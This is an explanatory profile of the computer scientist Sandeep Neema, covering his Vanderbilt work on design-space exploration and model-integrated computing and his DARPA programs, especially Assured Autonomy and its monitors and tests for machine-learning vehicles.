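# Sandeep Neema: career, research at Vanderbilt, and DARPA programs on trustworthy autonomous systems

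## Who is Sandeep Neema, and how has his career developed?

Sandeep Neema is a computer scientist at Vanderbilt University in Nashville, Tennessee. He works on methods for designing machines that depend on software, such as aircraft, drones and cars, and for showing that they are safe. In 2022 he became director of Vanderbilt's Institute for Software Integrated Systems. For the six years before that, he was a program manager at DARPA, the research agency of the US military, where he created three programs that combined artificial intelligence with engineered physical systems.

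Neema's work bears on the safety of autonomous machines, which is harder to verify when they use machine learning. Engineers can check a hand-written control program line by line against its specification, but they can't check a neural network that learned to recognize obstacles from examples in this way. On the road or under water, the network may also encounter conditions that its examples never covered. Assured Autonomy, one of Neema's DARPA programs, funded research teams to look for ways to make such machines trustworthy.

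Machines of this sort, such as cars with automatic braking, are cyber-physical systems, meaning that software senses and controls their physical parts. Nobody can judge a car's braking software in isolation, because a command that is harmless on dry asphalt may cause a skid on ice. The field took shape in the late 2000s, according to *About Us*, which the institute published under ICONS, the name it adopted in September 2026.

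The institute, part of Vanderbilt's School of Engineering, has its offices on Nashville's Music Row. It studies and builds systems with deeply embedded software. ICONS lists model-based design, real-time and embedded computing, sensor networks and security among its subjects.

A DARPA program manager is a specialist who joins the agency for a limited term. The manager proposes a research program, sets its question, largely decides which universities and companies to fund (DARPA calls them performers), and oversees their work. The performers do the research, so a program's results belong to them at least as much as to the manager.

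### Training and first posts

Neema earned a Bachelor of Technology in electrical engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology in New Delhi and a master's degree at Utah State University. He then moved to Vanderbilt for his doctorate. The institute's archive, in ISIS's *Sandeep Neema*, dates his doctoral work from August 1, 1997 to October 14, 2000. (ISIS was the institute's abbreviation until 2026.)

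Official biographies differ on the field of that doctorate. DARPA's 2016 staff page lists electrical engineering and computer science, as does a later biography on a website for security researchers, SoS-VO's *Sandeep Neema*. The institute's archive lists only computer science. His more recent institute profile, ISIS's *Sandeep Neema*, lists electrical engineering and computer engineering for both the doctorate and the master's degree, while the other biographies list only electrical engineering for the master's. The DARPA version is probably the most accurate. The same staff page describes his earlier Vanderbilt post as one in "electrical engineering and computer science", which suggests that the university then treated the two as a single field.

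He published his first paper in 1997, the year he began his doctorate. The dblp bibliography *Sandeep Neema* lists it as a paper with Ben Abbott on using fuzzy logic to schedule tasks that a computer must finish on time. By 1999 he was publishing with Ted Bapty and Janos Sztipanovits, and he was still writing papers with both in 2018.

After his doctorate, Neema stayed at Vanderbilt. By August 2013, when the university's news office listed press coverage of the institute's software for designing a Marine Corps amphibious vehicle, Vanderbilt's web page *Sandeep Neema* gave his title as research associate professor. He was also a senior research scientist at the institute. His research then was mostly on model-integrated computing, in which engineers describe a system in formal models and generate analyses and code from them. DARPA funded some of this work. The agency's staff page lists three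 of its programs he took part in before joining as a program manager: Transformative Apps, Adaptive Vehicle Make, and Model-based Integration of Embedded Systems.

### Six years at DARPA

Neema joined DARPA's Information Innovation Office in July 2016 and left in September 2022. According to his DARPA speaker biography, *Dr. Sandeep Neema*, he "conceived, developed, and managed" programs at the intersection of artificial intelligence and cyber-physical systems. The programs it names are Assured Autonomy, on safety evidence for machines that learn; Symbiotic Design for Cyber Physical Systems, on AI that helps engineers design machines; and Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, on methods that combine learning from data with explicit rules.

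The job reduced his research output. dblp lists twelve publications for him in 2005, a busy year, but only one each in 2017, 2018 and 2019, and then none until 2023. For his work between 2017 and 2023, the programs are a better record than his publications.

In August 2020, two years before he left DARPA, he became a professor of computer science at Vanderbilt, with a courtesy appointment in electrical and computer engineering. His speaker biography and his SoS-VO biography both list the dates of the two posts, but it is unclear from them whether he took leave from the university, taught part-time, or held the professorship in name only until he returned. On October 4, 2022, days after his DARPA term ended, he had a ten-minute slot to present Assured Autonomy at the agency's DARPA Forward event. The event program listed him as a Vanderbilt professor.

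### Director of the institute

His return coincided with a change in the institute's governance. In September 2022 the School of Engineering put a five-person Executive Council in charge. The council elects a chair, who serves a three-year term as the institute's director, and Neema was the first. The other members were Sztipanovits (the previous director), Gabor Karsai, Xenofon Koutsoukos and Jonathan Sprinkle. In Vanderbilt University's *Executive Council established to lead engineering institute*, Sztipanovits attributed the change to the rising number of faculty, research staff and students, and to the need for a form of governance that could grow with them.

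According to dblp, all four of the other members had written papers or handbook chapters with Neema, some of them many times. He was a long-standing colleague when the council made him chair, and he had spent six years in research funding.

The institute began on March 16, 1998 with five researchers and had grown to more than 150 people by its 25th anniversary, which it marked on September 7, 2023. As director, Neema opened the day, and he later shared a session on future research with Padma Raghavan, the university's vice provost for research. He singled out applications of AI in transportation, design automation and bioinformatics, according to Vanderbilt University's *Institute for Software Integrated Systems celebrates 25 years of growth*.

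In 2024 he also had a part in planning Vanderbilt's newly announced College of Connected Computing, which would cover computer science, AI and data science. It was to be the university's first new college since a merger with a music school in 1981. A faculty task force was to advise on its departments, degree programs and research infrastructure. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt to establish a college dedicated to computing, AI and data science* lists Neema, as chair of the institute's council, and Sprinkle among the task force's 24 regular members. The institute therefore had a voice in the plans, but the list doesn't show what Neema argued for.

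### Research since 2022

Neema resumed publishing in 2023 with work on large language models. In one paper, he, Susmit Jha and others used formal methods, or mathematical checks, to guide repeated prompting and so reduce a model's false statements. Another paper paired a language model with a satisfiability solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Its title refers to counterexample-guided synthesis, an old software verification method in which one component proposes a solution, a checker returns a case where it fails, and the first component tries again.

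Velasquez, Bhatt and six colleagues, including Neema, published the general argument behind this line of work in May 2025, in *Neurosymbolic AI as an antithesis to scaling laws*. They objected to the field's reliance on ever more data, computing power and model parameters. They disputed what the computer scientist Richard Sutton calls the bitter lesson, his view that general methods which exploit more computation have, over time, beaten methods that build in human knowledge.

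The alternative that Velasquez and colleagues propose treats training as moving downhill on a landscape, where each point is a setting of the network's parameters and the height is the network's error. A small network is enough where the landscape is smooth, but current practice in sharp regions is to add data and parameters until the landscape becomes smooth enough. On reaching a sharp region, their system would instead translate what the network has learned into symbols, such as logical rules or equations, reason with those, and translate the result back into the network at a smoother place. A small network would then be enough for the rest of the descent.

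This is a vision, and its support comes from narrower systems that other researchers built. The most striking predicts how an off-road vehicle will move. Its designers built conservation laws from physics into the model, and it matched the best existing system with 1% of the training data, 0.1% of the training time and 96.9% fewer parameters. The rules for that task were known in advance, but it is much less obvious what equations would help a camera system tell a pedestrian from a shadow.

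Despite the title, the authors end by calling symbolic methods complementary to scaling. They concede, for instance, that AlphaStar, a game-playing system that did far worse without human strategies, might have found good strategies by itself with enough training. Their claim that models pick up statistical patterns and do not learn to reason has held up least well, because it relied on tests of systems from 2024 and earlier, which newer models far outperform. The argument for using small models on vehicles with little power and computing capacity doesn't depend on that claim, and is more relevant to the machines Neema works on.

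Neema is first author of the other substantial paper of 2025, *On the Evaluation of Engineering Artificial General Intelligence*. In it, Neema, Jha and colleagues (2025) give their affiliation as P-1 AI, a company in San Francisco, and Neema's email address is a company one. Neither the paper's title page nor his Vanderbilt profile lists the position he held at P-1 AI.

The paper asks how one would measure whether an AI agent can do the work of an engineer of physical systems. (It leaves software engineering out.) Ordinary benchmarks have an answer key, whereas a request for, say, an aircraft's cooling system has many acceptable answers. The authors grade the difficulty of engineering tasks along three dimensions:

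- **Direction.** Working out how far a given drone can fly is a forward problem. Designing a drone to fly a given distance is the inverse, and harder, because many designs would do and most engineering tools only run forward.
- **Behavior.** A task may concern only the static structure of a design, or also how it behaves over time.
- **Scope.** In a closed world someone has already bounded the choices, for example with a template. In an open world the engineer must also work out which choices and which tests matter.

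Six levels follow, with names from Bloom's taxonomy, which educators use to classify learning goals. An agent at the lowest level, "Remember", recalls facts such as equations and the properties of standard components. "Understand" adds forward problems about static designs, and "Apply" adds behavior over time. An agent at "Analyze" can solve some inverse problems. "Create" requires producing a full design from requirements in a partly open world, and "Reflect", the highest level, requires solving both forward and inverse problems in a fully open one.

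Neema and colleagues chose Bloom's scheme over models of how human professionals mature because those models require someone to observe a person's behavior over time, while Bloom's levels translate into test questions. The lower levels are therefore easy to score, but at the top somebody still has to decide whether an unfamiliar design is good. Safety is one of the many constraints that a design has to satisfy.

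A third paper from 2025 is closer to the institute's traditional work. Neema, Karsai and seven others reported a hardware-in-the-loop evaluation of autonomous underwater vehicles. In such a test, engineers connect real hardware to a simulation so they can study its behavior before risking a vehicle at sea. The hardware here was a small computer of the kind a vehicle can carry.

### The hackathon and the new name

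Underwater vehicles were also part of the Mission Autonomy Hackathon, a student competition that Vanderbilt and Amazon Web Services (AWS) held in Nashville from October 6 to 10, 2025. Neema and Michael Almeida of AWS signed the invitation, SoS-VO's *Mission Autonomy Hackathon at Vanderbilt (Oct 6–10, 2025)*, as the event's planning team and gave the opening remarks. Students worked in teams of six or seven on missions such as protecting maritime infrastructure, scouting with drone swarms, coordinating disaster response and guarding supply chains. They had five days to build a prototype with cloud services, onboard machine learning and simulators, and to take it from pre-mission planning through post-mission analysis. Prizes totaled $70,000.

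More than 100 students took part, according to the University of Florida's *UF Engineering teams take top honors at Mission Autonomy Hackathon* (2025). That figure may be slightly high, since the event's site shows 13 teams, or 78 to 91 students if every team was full. A Florida team won the $25,000 grand prize with a system that let several submarines share their positions and sensor contacts with one another and the cloud. Another Florida team won $10,000 for using drones to spot threats to a convoy and reroute its vehicles.

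Vanderbilt University's *Mission Autonomy Hackathon* gives judges' scores that have some bearing on Neema's field. The nine student teams on the scoreboard averaged about 6.8 out of 10 for novelty and 6.6 for a working prototype, but 5.6 for testing and validation and 4.8 for security and compliance. The sample is small and the teams had only five days, but they found it easier to make an autonomous system run than to show that it could be trusted.

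In 2026 Vanderbilt selected Neema for its Excellence in Corporate Collaboration Award for his work on the event, as ICONS announced.

On September 15, 2026, the university announced the institute's new name, the Institute for Convergent Software Integrated Systems, or ICONS. The institute explains that the word "system" has changed meaning. In the late 1990s it meant a small computer network and the software embedded in it. Now it may mean a highway that human drivers share with AI-driven vehicles, or a patient whose illness researchers model to help choose a treatment. Work on such systems draws on medicine and policy as well as engineering, and "convergent" refers to this mix of disciplines. ICONS also describes a shift from using models and symbolic reasoning alone to combining them with neural networks and other techniques that learn from data. Neema pursued the same combination in his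 last DARPA program and in his 2025 paper with Velasquez.

He probably still directs the institute under its new name, but this is unconfirmed. A three-year term from September 2022 would have ended in September 2025, and his institute profile still listed him as director that November, so he seems to have stayed on. The award shows that he was still active at Vanderbilt in 2026 but doesn't confirm that he was still director.

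## What did Neema work on at Vanderbilt before DARPA?

Neema spent most of the two decades before he joined DARPA studying how engineers can find the designs that work, out of a vast number of possible ones, without building or simulating each one. He worked first on computers that process signals and images, then on car software, and finally on military vehicles. His work builds on model-integrated computing, an approach his Vanderbilt colleagues began developing before he arrived.

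### Model-integrated computing

Software that controls a machine has to give the right answer at the right time. In *Model-Integrated Development of Embedded Software*, Karsai, Sztipanovits and colleagues (2003) give the example of an aircraft that handles quite differently because its flight-control computer updates 25 times a second instead of 80. The slower rate may result from a decision that seemed unrelated to flying, such as putting a busy task on a processor with a slow network connection. Engineers often find such problems only when they assemble the system, or once it is in operation. Karsai and colleagues therefore model the hardware and the surroundings along with the software, so that engineers can find such problems during design.

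The work starts with a modeling language for one engineering domain. The language defines the concepts that engineers in that domain already use, the rules for combining them, a notation, and what each model means. For signal processing, the concepts include processing blocks and the data flows between them, and one rule is that a flow may connect only ports that handle the same type of data. The language is defined by a formal model, called a metamodel, which a general-purpose editor can read to configure itself for that domain.

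Engineers then use the language to build several models of a particular system. Karsai and colleagues describe a target-recognition system that uses different algorithms and hardware configurations to find a target, track it at three ranges, and choose an aim point. One model shows the software blocks, another shows the processors and the links between them, and a third records assumptions about the environment, such as how many targets to expect. Engineers also specify which block runs on which processor.

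Finally, translation programs convert the models into the forms other tools need. One translation may produce input for a simulator that checks the algorithms, while others produce code that connects the software components, or a schedule for running them. When requirements change, the engineers change the models and generate the system again. But an analysis is reliable only if the translation it depends on is accurate, and if the modeling language changes, somebody has to convert all the existing models.

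Janos Sztipanovits and Gabor Karsai did much of the early work on model-integrated computing. *Model-Integrated Computing* (Sztipanovits and Karsai, 1997) presented the approach together with the Multigraph Architecture, a set of tools that had evolved over the previous decade. Boeing used it to analyze fault detection for the International Space Station program, and DuPont and the carmaker Saturn used it in manufacturing. Ted Bapty's work with Neema was closer to hardware. *Model-Integrated Tools for the Design of Dynamically Reconfigurable Systems* (Bapty, Neema and colleagues, 2000) addressed computers that can rearrange their own circuits, and the two men later led Vanderbilt's vehicle-design project together. The four men's contributions are hard to separate completely because they kept writing together. All four, for instance, contributed to *The Model-Integrated Computing Tool Suite*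 (2010).

### Doctoral research on adaptive computers

Neema's dissertation, *System Level Synthesis of Adaptive Computing Systems*, is dated May 2001, though the institute's archive lists him as finishing his doctorate some months earlier. *Design Space Representation and Management for Model-Based Embedded System Synthesis* (Neema, 2001), a technical report that reads like two chapters of the dissertation, explains the method. DARPA funded the research.

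Neema defines an adaptive computing system as one that changes its structure as it runs. His formal definition includes a finite set of operating modes, the events and conditions that trigger a switch between them, the available hardware, and a set of configurations, with one configuration assigned to each mode. A configuration specifies the software components, the data flows between them, and the processor or chip that runs each component.

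Most design methods of the time modeled a single design. Neema added a component he called a template, which has a fixed interface and several alternative implementations. A filter, for example, might be a program on an ordinary processor or a circuit on a reprogrammable chip. An alternative can contain further templates, so a small model can describe an enormous number of designs. If every compound part contains four templates, every template offers three alternatives, and the nesting is three levels deep, then by Neema's formula 1,728 basic components define 3⁸⁴ designs, or roughly 10⁴⁰.

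Nobody can test that many designs individually, so Neema proposed to discard them in stages, starting with the tests that took the least effort. In his sketch, logical rules and rough performance limits reduce about ten billion designs to 100–1,000. High-level simulation reduces these to 5–10, and detailed simulation of the hardware leaves one or two for engineers to build and measure.

The first stage uses several kinds of rules. A compatibility rule might require that if a signal transform runs in hardware, its inverse does too. Other rules assign a component to a particular chip, or limit the delay, chip area or power consumption of the whole system. A rule may also apply in only one mode, such as a stricter delay limit in the last phase of tracking.

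### How decision diagrams avoid a list

For example, suppose a device has three stages, with 4, 3 and 5 options, which gives 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 designs. If a rule allows option A in the first stage only with option X in the second, it excludes pairing A with the other two second-stage options. Each excluded pair could go with any of the five third-stage options, so the rule removes 2 × 5 = 10 designs and leaves 50.

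A program could list 60 designs and cross out the ten invalid ones, but it could not list 10³⁰. Neema's program therefore gives every option a binary code. The example needs two binary digits for the first stage, two for the second and three for the third, so seven yes-or-no variables identify any design. A single logical formula over these variables can be true for the valid designs and false for everything else.

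The program stores this formula as an ordered binary decision diagram, a kind of flowchart that tests the variables in a fixed order and ends in "valid" or "invalid". The diagram saves space by joining routes that have the same continuation. In the example, ten pairs of first- and second-stage options satisfy the rule, and all of them allow the same five third-stage options, so the diagram needs only one copy of the third stage. A fourth stage with five unrestricted options would raise the number of designs from 50 to 250 but add only a few more tests to the diagram.

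The program applies a rule by writing it as a formula too ("not A, or X") and joining it to the first formula with a logical "and". The combined formula represents every design that satisfies both, so the program doesn't have to examine the designs one at a time.

Limits on delay are harder to express, because the program has to do arithmetic in yes-or-no logic. Delays add up along a chain of components, and each parallel branch has to meet the limit separately. Neema simplified the problem by ignoring scheduling and competition for processors, so his program computes a best case. This is sensible for a first filter, because a design that misses the limit even in the best case would also miss it in practice. The program therefore doesn't reject good designs, as long as the figures for the individual components are right, but some of the designs it keeps will fail later in simulation.

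Neema reports that the method handled spaces of around 10³⁰ designs. It can also fail, because some diagrams grow exponentially as the program applies the rules. The order of the rules doesn't change the final set of designs, but it affects how long the search takes and sometimes whether it can finish. He left open how to choose a good order.

### DESERT and car software

The method was soon applied in the car industry. Neema, Sztipanovits and Karsai (2003), in *Constraint-Based Design-Space Exploration and Model Synthesis*, describe DESERT, short for Design Space Exploration Tool. The institute's record of the paper also lists a fourth author, Ken Butts, who had earlier described carmakers' need for such a tool. For each of 130 vehicle types, engineers had to choose 75 to 100 component models from thousands to model the engine and transmission controls. A complete model had over 2,000 data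 connections, and choosing one component could rule out or require others.

The components were models in Simulink, a program for simulating control systems. DESERT strips each one down to its inputs, outputs and adjustable parameters. Engineers arrange the stripped components into a design space and write the rules, and the tool encodes the space as a decision diagram and prunes it. After the engineer picks one of the remaining designs, DESERT restores the detail it removed and builds a full Simulink model. The search doesn't depend on Simulink or on cars, so the tool can also be useful in other kinds of engineering.

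DESERT only handles constraints that it can check from a design's structure, such as compatibility or total cost. Engineers still need simulation to test behavior, such as whether a car responds smoothly to the accelerator. The tool's diagrams can also grow explosively, so users choose which constraints to apply and in what order. Neema and his co-authors were experimenting with solvers that look for one acceptable design instead of all of them, and a later tool, DesertFD, used solvers to prune the design space.

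The team worked closely with Ford's research group, and by 2003 engineers were trying the prototype in real vehicle programs. The paper says that DESERT increased productivity but gives no measurements, so it is better evidence that Ford found the tool worth trying than of how much work the tool saved.

The research continued for more than a decade. Himanshu Neema, Lattmann and colleagues, including Sandeep Neema, Bapty, Sztipanovits and Karsai, applied design-space exploration to cyber-physical systems in *Design Space Exploration and Manipulation for Cyber Physical Systems* (2014).

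### Embedded systems and soldiers' phones

DARPA's staff page doesn't describe what Neema did in the Model-based Integration of Embedded Systems program. His work on exchanging models between engineering tools fits the program's title. For example, Vanderbilt lists a technical report he wrote in 2001 on how Simulink organizes its data. It is unclear whether the program paid for that work.

Neema's role is clearer in a project on military smartphones. He was principal investigator on a $17.2 million award that DARPA gave the institute in September 2012 to speed up work on Android Mobile Middleware Objects (AMMO). The award was larger than the institute's two contracts for vehicle-design tools combined. AMMO was probably his part in Transformative Apps.

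Middleware is software that sits between a device's operating system and its applications. AMMO gave developers of military apps a common way to communicate and share the phone's resources, so that ordinary smartphones could take over and extend the work of tactical radios. The apps were meant to help soldiers find their way back to base and avoid likely ambush points and friendly fire. The project began with $500,000 in 2010, and by the time of the larger award more than 2,000 troops overseas had the system, according to Vanderbilt University's *ISIS software project receives $17.2M contract from DARPA*. AMMO was used much more widely than DESERT was in its trials at Ford, though the number of users doesn't show how well the phones performed.

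### META and the contest to design a Marine vehicle

Neema's best-known work of this period was for Adaptive Vehicle Make, a group of DARPA programs that began in 2010 and aimed to cut the time and cost of developing military vehicles by a factor of five or more. Contractors usually divide a new vehicle among separate teams, build a prototype, find that it misses its requirements, and start again. *OpenMETA* (2014), a paper on the tools that came out of the programs, attributes these costly cycles to treating design concerns separately when they affect one another. DARPA wanted vehicle makers to work more like chip makers, who have a good record of getting complex products right the first time.

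Under META, the program for design software, DARPA made 13 awards to contractors that included Boeing and BAE Systems. Two went to Vanderbilt, one under Bapty and one under Neema. Their project received $5.2 million in its first phase, which began in late 2010. According to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt wins $9.3M DARPA contract to evolve tools for military vehicle design* (2013), DARPA awarded a further $9.3 million over two years in 2013, and the partners included Georgia Tech, MIT and Oregon State. The main tool, CyPhy, let designers combine digital models of components and analyze how well they would work together.

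DARPA tested the tools publicly through the Fast, Adaptable, Next-Generation Ground Vehicle (FANG) contests, in which any US citizen could help design an amphibious vehicle for the Marine Corps. It planned three contests, according to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt plays role in contests to build Marine combat vehicle* (2012), with prizes of $1 million for the drivetrain, $1 million for the chassis and other subsystems, and $2 million for a complete vehicle. Contestants worked together on VehicleFORGE, a website the institute built and ran under Larry Howard. The engineering firm Ricardo supplied digital models of parts such as wheels and transmissions.

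Neema wanted to let people design a vehicle without owning the factory to make it. He said in Vanderbilt University's *ISIS plays key role in efforts to revolutionize military manufacturing* that only a firm that could manage a complete production run could do such design work at the time. The aim was to "detangle design from production" and make the process "more open, innovative and competitive".

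The first contest ran from January 14 to April 22, 2013, and drew more than 1,000 people in over 200 teams. DARPA (2013) announced that the $1 million prize went to Ground Systems, a three-person team with members in Ohio, Texas and California. Another finalist team had met through VehicleFORGE, and one person working alone produced another top design. So the tools let in people whom a normal defense contract would have excluded. But the judges scored designs, and their scores don't prove that the drivetrains would work.

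DARPA therefore had Ricardo build a prototype of the winning design for testing. According to DARPA's program archive, the tests "verified the new design paradigm". This was the agency's assessment of its own program, and it was based on one drivetrain.

In February 2014 DARPA canceled both remaining open competitions, giving up on letting the public design the rest of the vehicle, and said it would move the technology to a new national institute for digital manufacturing years ahead of plan (DARPA, 2014). It presented this as a success, but also said that open contests were a poor fit because military design takes specific engineering qualifications and some of the material is too sensitive for the public. Both problems were foreseeable in 2012. DARPA also acknowledged that even its most developed tools were less mature than commercial software. The announcement gives no measured reduction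 in development time to compare with the fivefold goal.

Before the first contest opened, a Senate committee reviewing the 2012 defense budget objected that FANG did "not adequately address" armor and other safety matters, as Popular Science's *How The First Crowdsourced Military Vehicle Can Remake the Future of Defense Manufacturing* reported. Jay Rogers, whose company Local Motors had just built a vehicle for DARPA from a crowdsourced design, replied that a new vehicle can be designed for roadside bombs from the start, whereas the army was bolting armor onto Humvees not designed to resist blasts. His point about old vehicles is fair, but his company had built a supply and rescue car, which couldn't show that a crowd could design a troop carrier that would protect a squad of Marines.

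Hasik (2014) wrote in *Crowdsourcing the New New Thing?* that the Marines' previous amphibious vehicle failed because its requirements asked for more than any single machine could deliver, a problem that better design software can't solve by itself. An engineer and former Marine officer told him that the hard part is deciding what a vehicle must do, and that DARPA could succeed if it revised requirements and designs together. By December 2014 Hasik had still seen no complete vehicle, but he thought such experiments were worth funding.

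One stated purpose of DESERT, part of Neema's earlier research, was to detect when no combination of components satisfies all the rules. The Marines would have learned early from such a result that their requirements conflicted, at least for the components in the library. Someone with authority over the requirements would still have had to decide which one to relax.

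## How did Neema propose to make learning machines safe, and what did Assured Autonomy show?

Neema's earlier methods relied on describing a machine part by part in a model, which doesn't work for a neural network. In 2017 he launched Assured Autonomy at DARPA to find other ways to show that a machine containing such a network is safe. The teams it funded built good tools for finding failures, and other tools that step in when a network meets unfamiliar conditions. Their published results fall well short of a safety guarantee.

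When DARPA (2017) announced Assured Autonomy, Neema said that safety standards were written mainly for systems with a human in control and assume that deployed systems "do not learn and evolve". A regulator who approves a brake controller, for example, approves a fixed program. If the controller keeps learning after approval, the car may no longer behave as it did in the tests.

One alternative is to drive the cars and count the crashes. Neema (2017), in *Assured Autonomy*, cited a report by the research organization RAND to say that this would take 11 billion miles and 500 years, and put the cost at $6 billion. The mileage and years match the report, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*. It calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that their fatality rate was 20% below the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting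 the difference, they would need to drive 11.3 billion miles. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, covers 21.9 million miles a year and would take 518 years. RAND's summary of results gives no cost. Neema's $6 billion works out at about 55 cents a mile, so it may be the cost of running cars that far.

A fleet of 10,000 cars would need about five years instead of 500, but miles driven with old software don't show that a new version is safe. The mileage needed depends on what the test has to show. Detecting a 5% improvement in the fatality rate would take 215 billion miles, while detecting a 20% improvement in the injury rate would take 161 million. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers needed other methods as well as road tests, and that some uncertainty would remain even then.

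### Claims and conditional evidence

Process-based standards prescribe how engineers should develop a system, for example which documents to write and which tests to run. Neema preferred a goal-based approach, in which engineers state what the finished machine must do, such as stay on the runway, and then provide evidence that it does. Approving a machine this way is harder, because an inspector has to judge whether the evidence supports the claim instead of checking that the company followed prescribed steps.

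Engineers set out such an argument in an assurance case, which divides a broad safety claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. Neema's slides present this as existing practice. He proposed adding conditional evidence, which supports a claim only while stated conditions hold, and continuing to check those conditions after the machine goes into service. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* calls this "continual assurance".

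The program had four technical areas. In the first, Design for Assurance, teams built tools to verify and test learning-enabled components, the parts whose behavior comes from training. This work produced the conditional evidence. Teams in the second area, Assurance Monitoring and Control, wrote runtime monitors to check the conditions during operation, and guards to override unsafe commands. Teams in the third, Dynamic Assurance, were to turn the assurance case into software that recalculates the confidence in each claim as monitor results come in. In the fourth, companies supplied vehicles and simulators and tested the other teams' tools on them.

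### Neema's braking example

Neema illustrated the difference with two braking systems. In the first, the driver presses a pedal and electronics operate the brakes. Engineers can assure the safety of that system. In the second, a neural network processes camera images to detect obstacles, and the car brakes by itself.

Neema gave no numbers, but suppose the car is traveling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), takes 0.5 seconds to react, and then slows at 8 m/s². It covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m before the brakes act and 20² ÷ (2 × 8) = 25 m while braking, for a total of 35 m. Engineers can therefore prove that the car will stop in time if the network reports a stationary obstacle when it is at least 35 m away. If the network first reports the obstacle at 30 m, the car hits it at about 9 m/s.

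This proof holds only if detection is timely, the delay is short, and the road is dry. On a wet road where the car can slow at only 4 m/s², it needs 60 m to stop.

If the car enters fog, a monitor detects that the camera's images no longer resemble the training images, and the assurance case can no longer rely on the evidence that the network detects obstacles at 35 m. If separate tests show that the network can detect obstacles in fog at 20 m, the car must slow to about 14 m/s to be able to stop within that distance. It must slow down before any obstacle appears, so the monitor must react to the fog itself.

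### How a monitor detects unfamiliar conditions

Vanderbilt built monitors of this kind for the program. Xenofon Koutsoukos and his team developed the method, which Karsai explained in *Assessing Robustness and Resilience of AI*. Engineers set aside part of the training data and score how unusual each set-aside example is. During operation, the monitor scores each new image and calculates *p*, the share of set-aside examples that are at least as unusual. If 4 out of 1,000 examples are at least as unusual as the image, *p* is 0.004, and a monitor that flags values below 0.01 flags the image.

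But about one ordinary image in a hundred also falls below that threshold. At ten images a second, the monitor would raise a false alarm about every ten seconds. Karsai therefore described ways to combine evidence over time. In one version, the monitor multiplies a running score by 0.5/√*p* for each image. An image with *p* = 0.01 multiplies the score by 5, so three in a row raise it 125-fold, while a typical image with *p* = 0.5 reduces it by about 30%. A single unusual image then has little effect. But in the braking example, the car travels another 2 m for every extra image the monitor waits for.

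An alarm is also ambiguous, because it can occur when conditions have changed, when a rare but ordinary image comes up, or when the training examples violate the method's assumption that they are independent of one another. Karsai reported that scoring the images by how well a second network could reconstruct them was "not robust" in experiments.

Another Vanderbilt team, led by Taylor Johnson, built a check that calculates every position the vehicle could reach in the next few moments under the current command. If any of those positions overlaps an obstacle, a simpler backup controller takes over. The check doesn't need to analyze the network, but it does need an accurate model of how the vehicle moves and a way to locate obstacles.

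### The targets

Neema marked his targets for the three phases as illustrative and asked applicants to propose their own measures.

| Measure | Before the program | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variables in the system that tools can verify | 10 or more | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Learning-enabled components in that system | none | 1–2 | 2–4 | 4–6 |
| Computing overhead of monitoring | – | 50% | 30% | 10% |
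| Items of conditional evidence in the assurance case | – | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed, relative to before | 10,000–100,000 trials | a tenth | a hundredth | a thousandth |

Meeting the last target would leave 10 to 100 physical trials. By RAND's formula, even 100 trials without a failure would show with 95% confidence only that the machine fails less than about 3% of the time. Evidence for a lower failure rate would have to come almost entirely from proofs, simulations and monitors.

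### What the first tests showed

Phase 1 lasted 18 months and ended with tests on an aircraft, a ground vehicle and an undersea vehicle, according to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020).

Boeing supplied a small aircraft and a simulator for taxiing tests. During the live exercise, the safety software detected an obstacle and steered the aircraft around it. When the camera's view was noisy or blocked, the software stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue. The engineering firm Collins Aerospace also tested its monitors on Boeing's taxiing system. When Collins simulated a defect in a learned component, the monitors intervened to keep the system safe, according to the program's website, the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal.

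The most detailed published results come from VerifAI, a toolkit from the University of California, Berkeley, that searches simulations for conditions in which a system fails. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes its use on TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental taxiing system. TaxiNet's neural network estimates the aircraft's position from a camera image, and a hand-written controller steers the aircraft. Boeing did not tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used to train the network, so they had to find the gaps in the training data themselves.

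The researchers ran more than 4,000 simulations of 30 seconds each, varying the time of day, the weather and the starting position. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 m of the centerline in ten seconds and stay there. It did so in only 55% of runs, and in 9% it left the runway. The network did badly in the early morning, where another runway crossed the aircraft's, and on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow moved across the picture. The researchers confirmed that the shadow was the cause by switching off shadows in the simulator, which removed the afternoon fluctuations. They also reran the failures with the true position in place of the network's estimate, and the aircraft met the requirement every time, which showed that the network was responsible for all of those failures.

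Retraining on more varied images raised the success rate to 82–83%. Another version, trained with extra images from near the crossing and the start of the runway, reached 86%, and the aircraft left the runway in 0.5% of runs, but this version did worse than the other retrained versions along the rest of the runway. When the researchers instead continued training one of the 82% networks with added images of the crossing, its success rate fell to 73%. They judged the 86% version's 14% failure rate "clearly not good enough" for a safety-critical system, and noted that TaxiNet was a prototype that Boeing did not intend to deploy.

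HRL Laboratories worked with an Army research center on the Polaris MRZR, a military off-road vehicle. HRL's tools first identified situations in which a learned component might go wrong, and simulations confirmed that these situations led to unsafe behavior. On the real vehicle, a learned component sorted laser measurements into "ground" and "non-ground" so that the vehicle could follow a planned path and avoid obstacles. HRL verified some mathematical properties of this component, and a monitor measured how far the vehicle departed from the model used in the proofs.

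Vanderbilt and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on the undersea vehicle, which had to inspect structures on the seafloor without a map. Vanderbilt contributed its ALC toolchain, which engineers use to collect training data, train and test a network, build monitors for it, and link the results to an assurance case. The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal's *ALC Toolchain* also lists ReSonAte, software that estimates changing risks during a mission. DARPA reported that the learned component significantly reduced the time and energy the mission took.

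DARPA's account does not give the size of that reduction, the number of trials, the monitors' detection and false-alarm rates, or the computing power the monitors used. Without these figures, readers cannot tell whether Phase 1 met targets such as the 50% limit on overhead. The tests show that the tools could work on real vehicles, but not how often they would fail. Neema said important work remained before anyone could deploy the technology.

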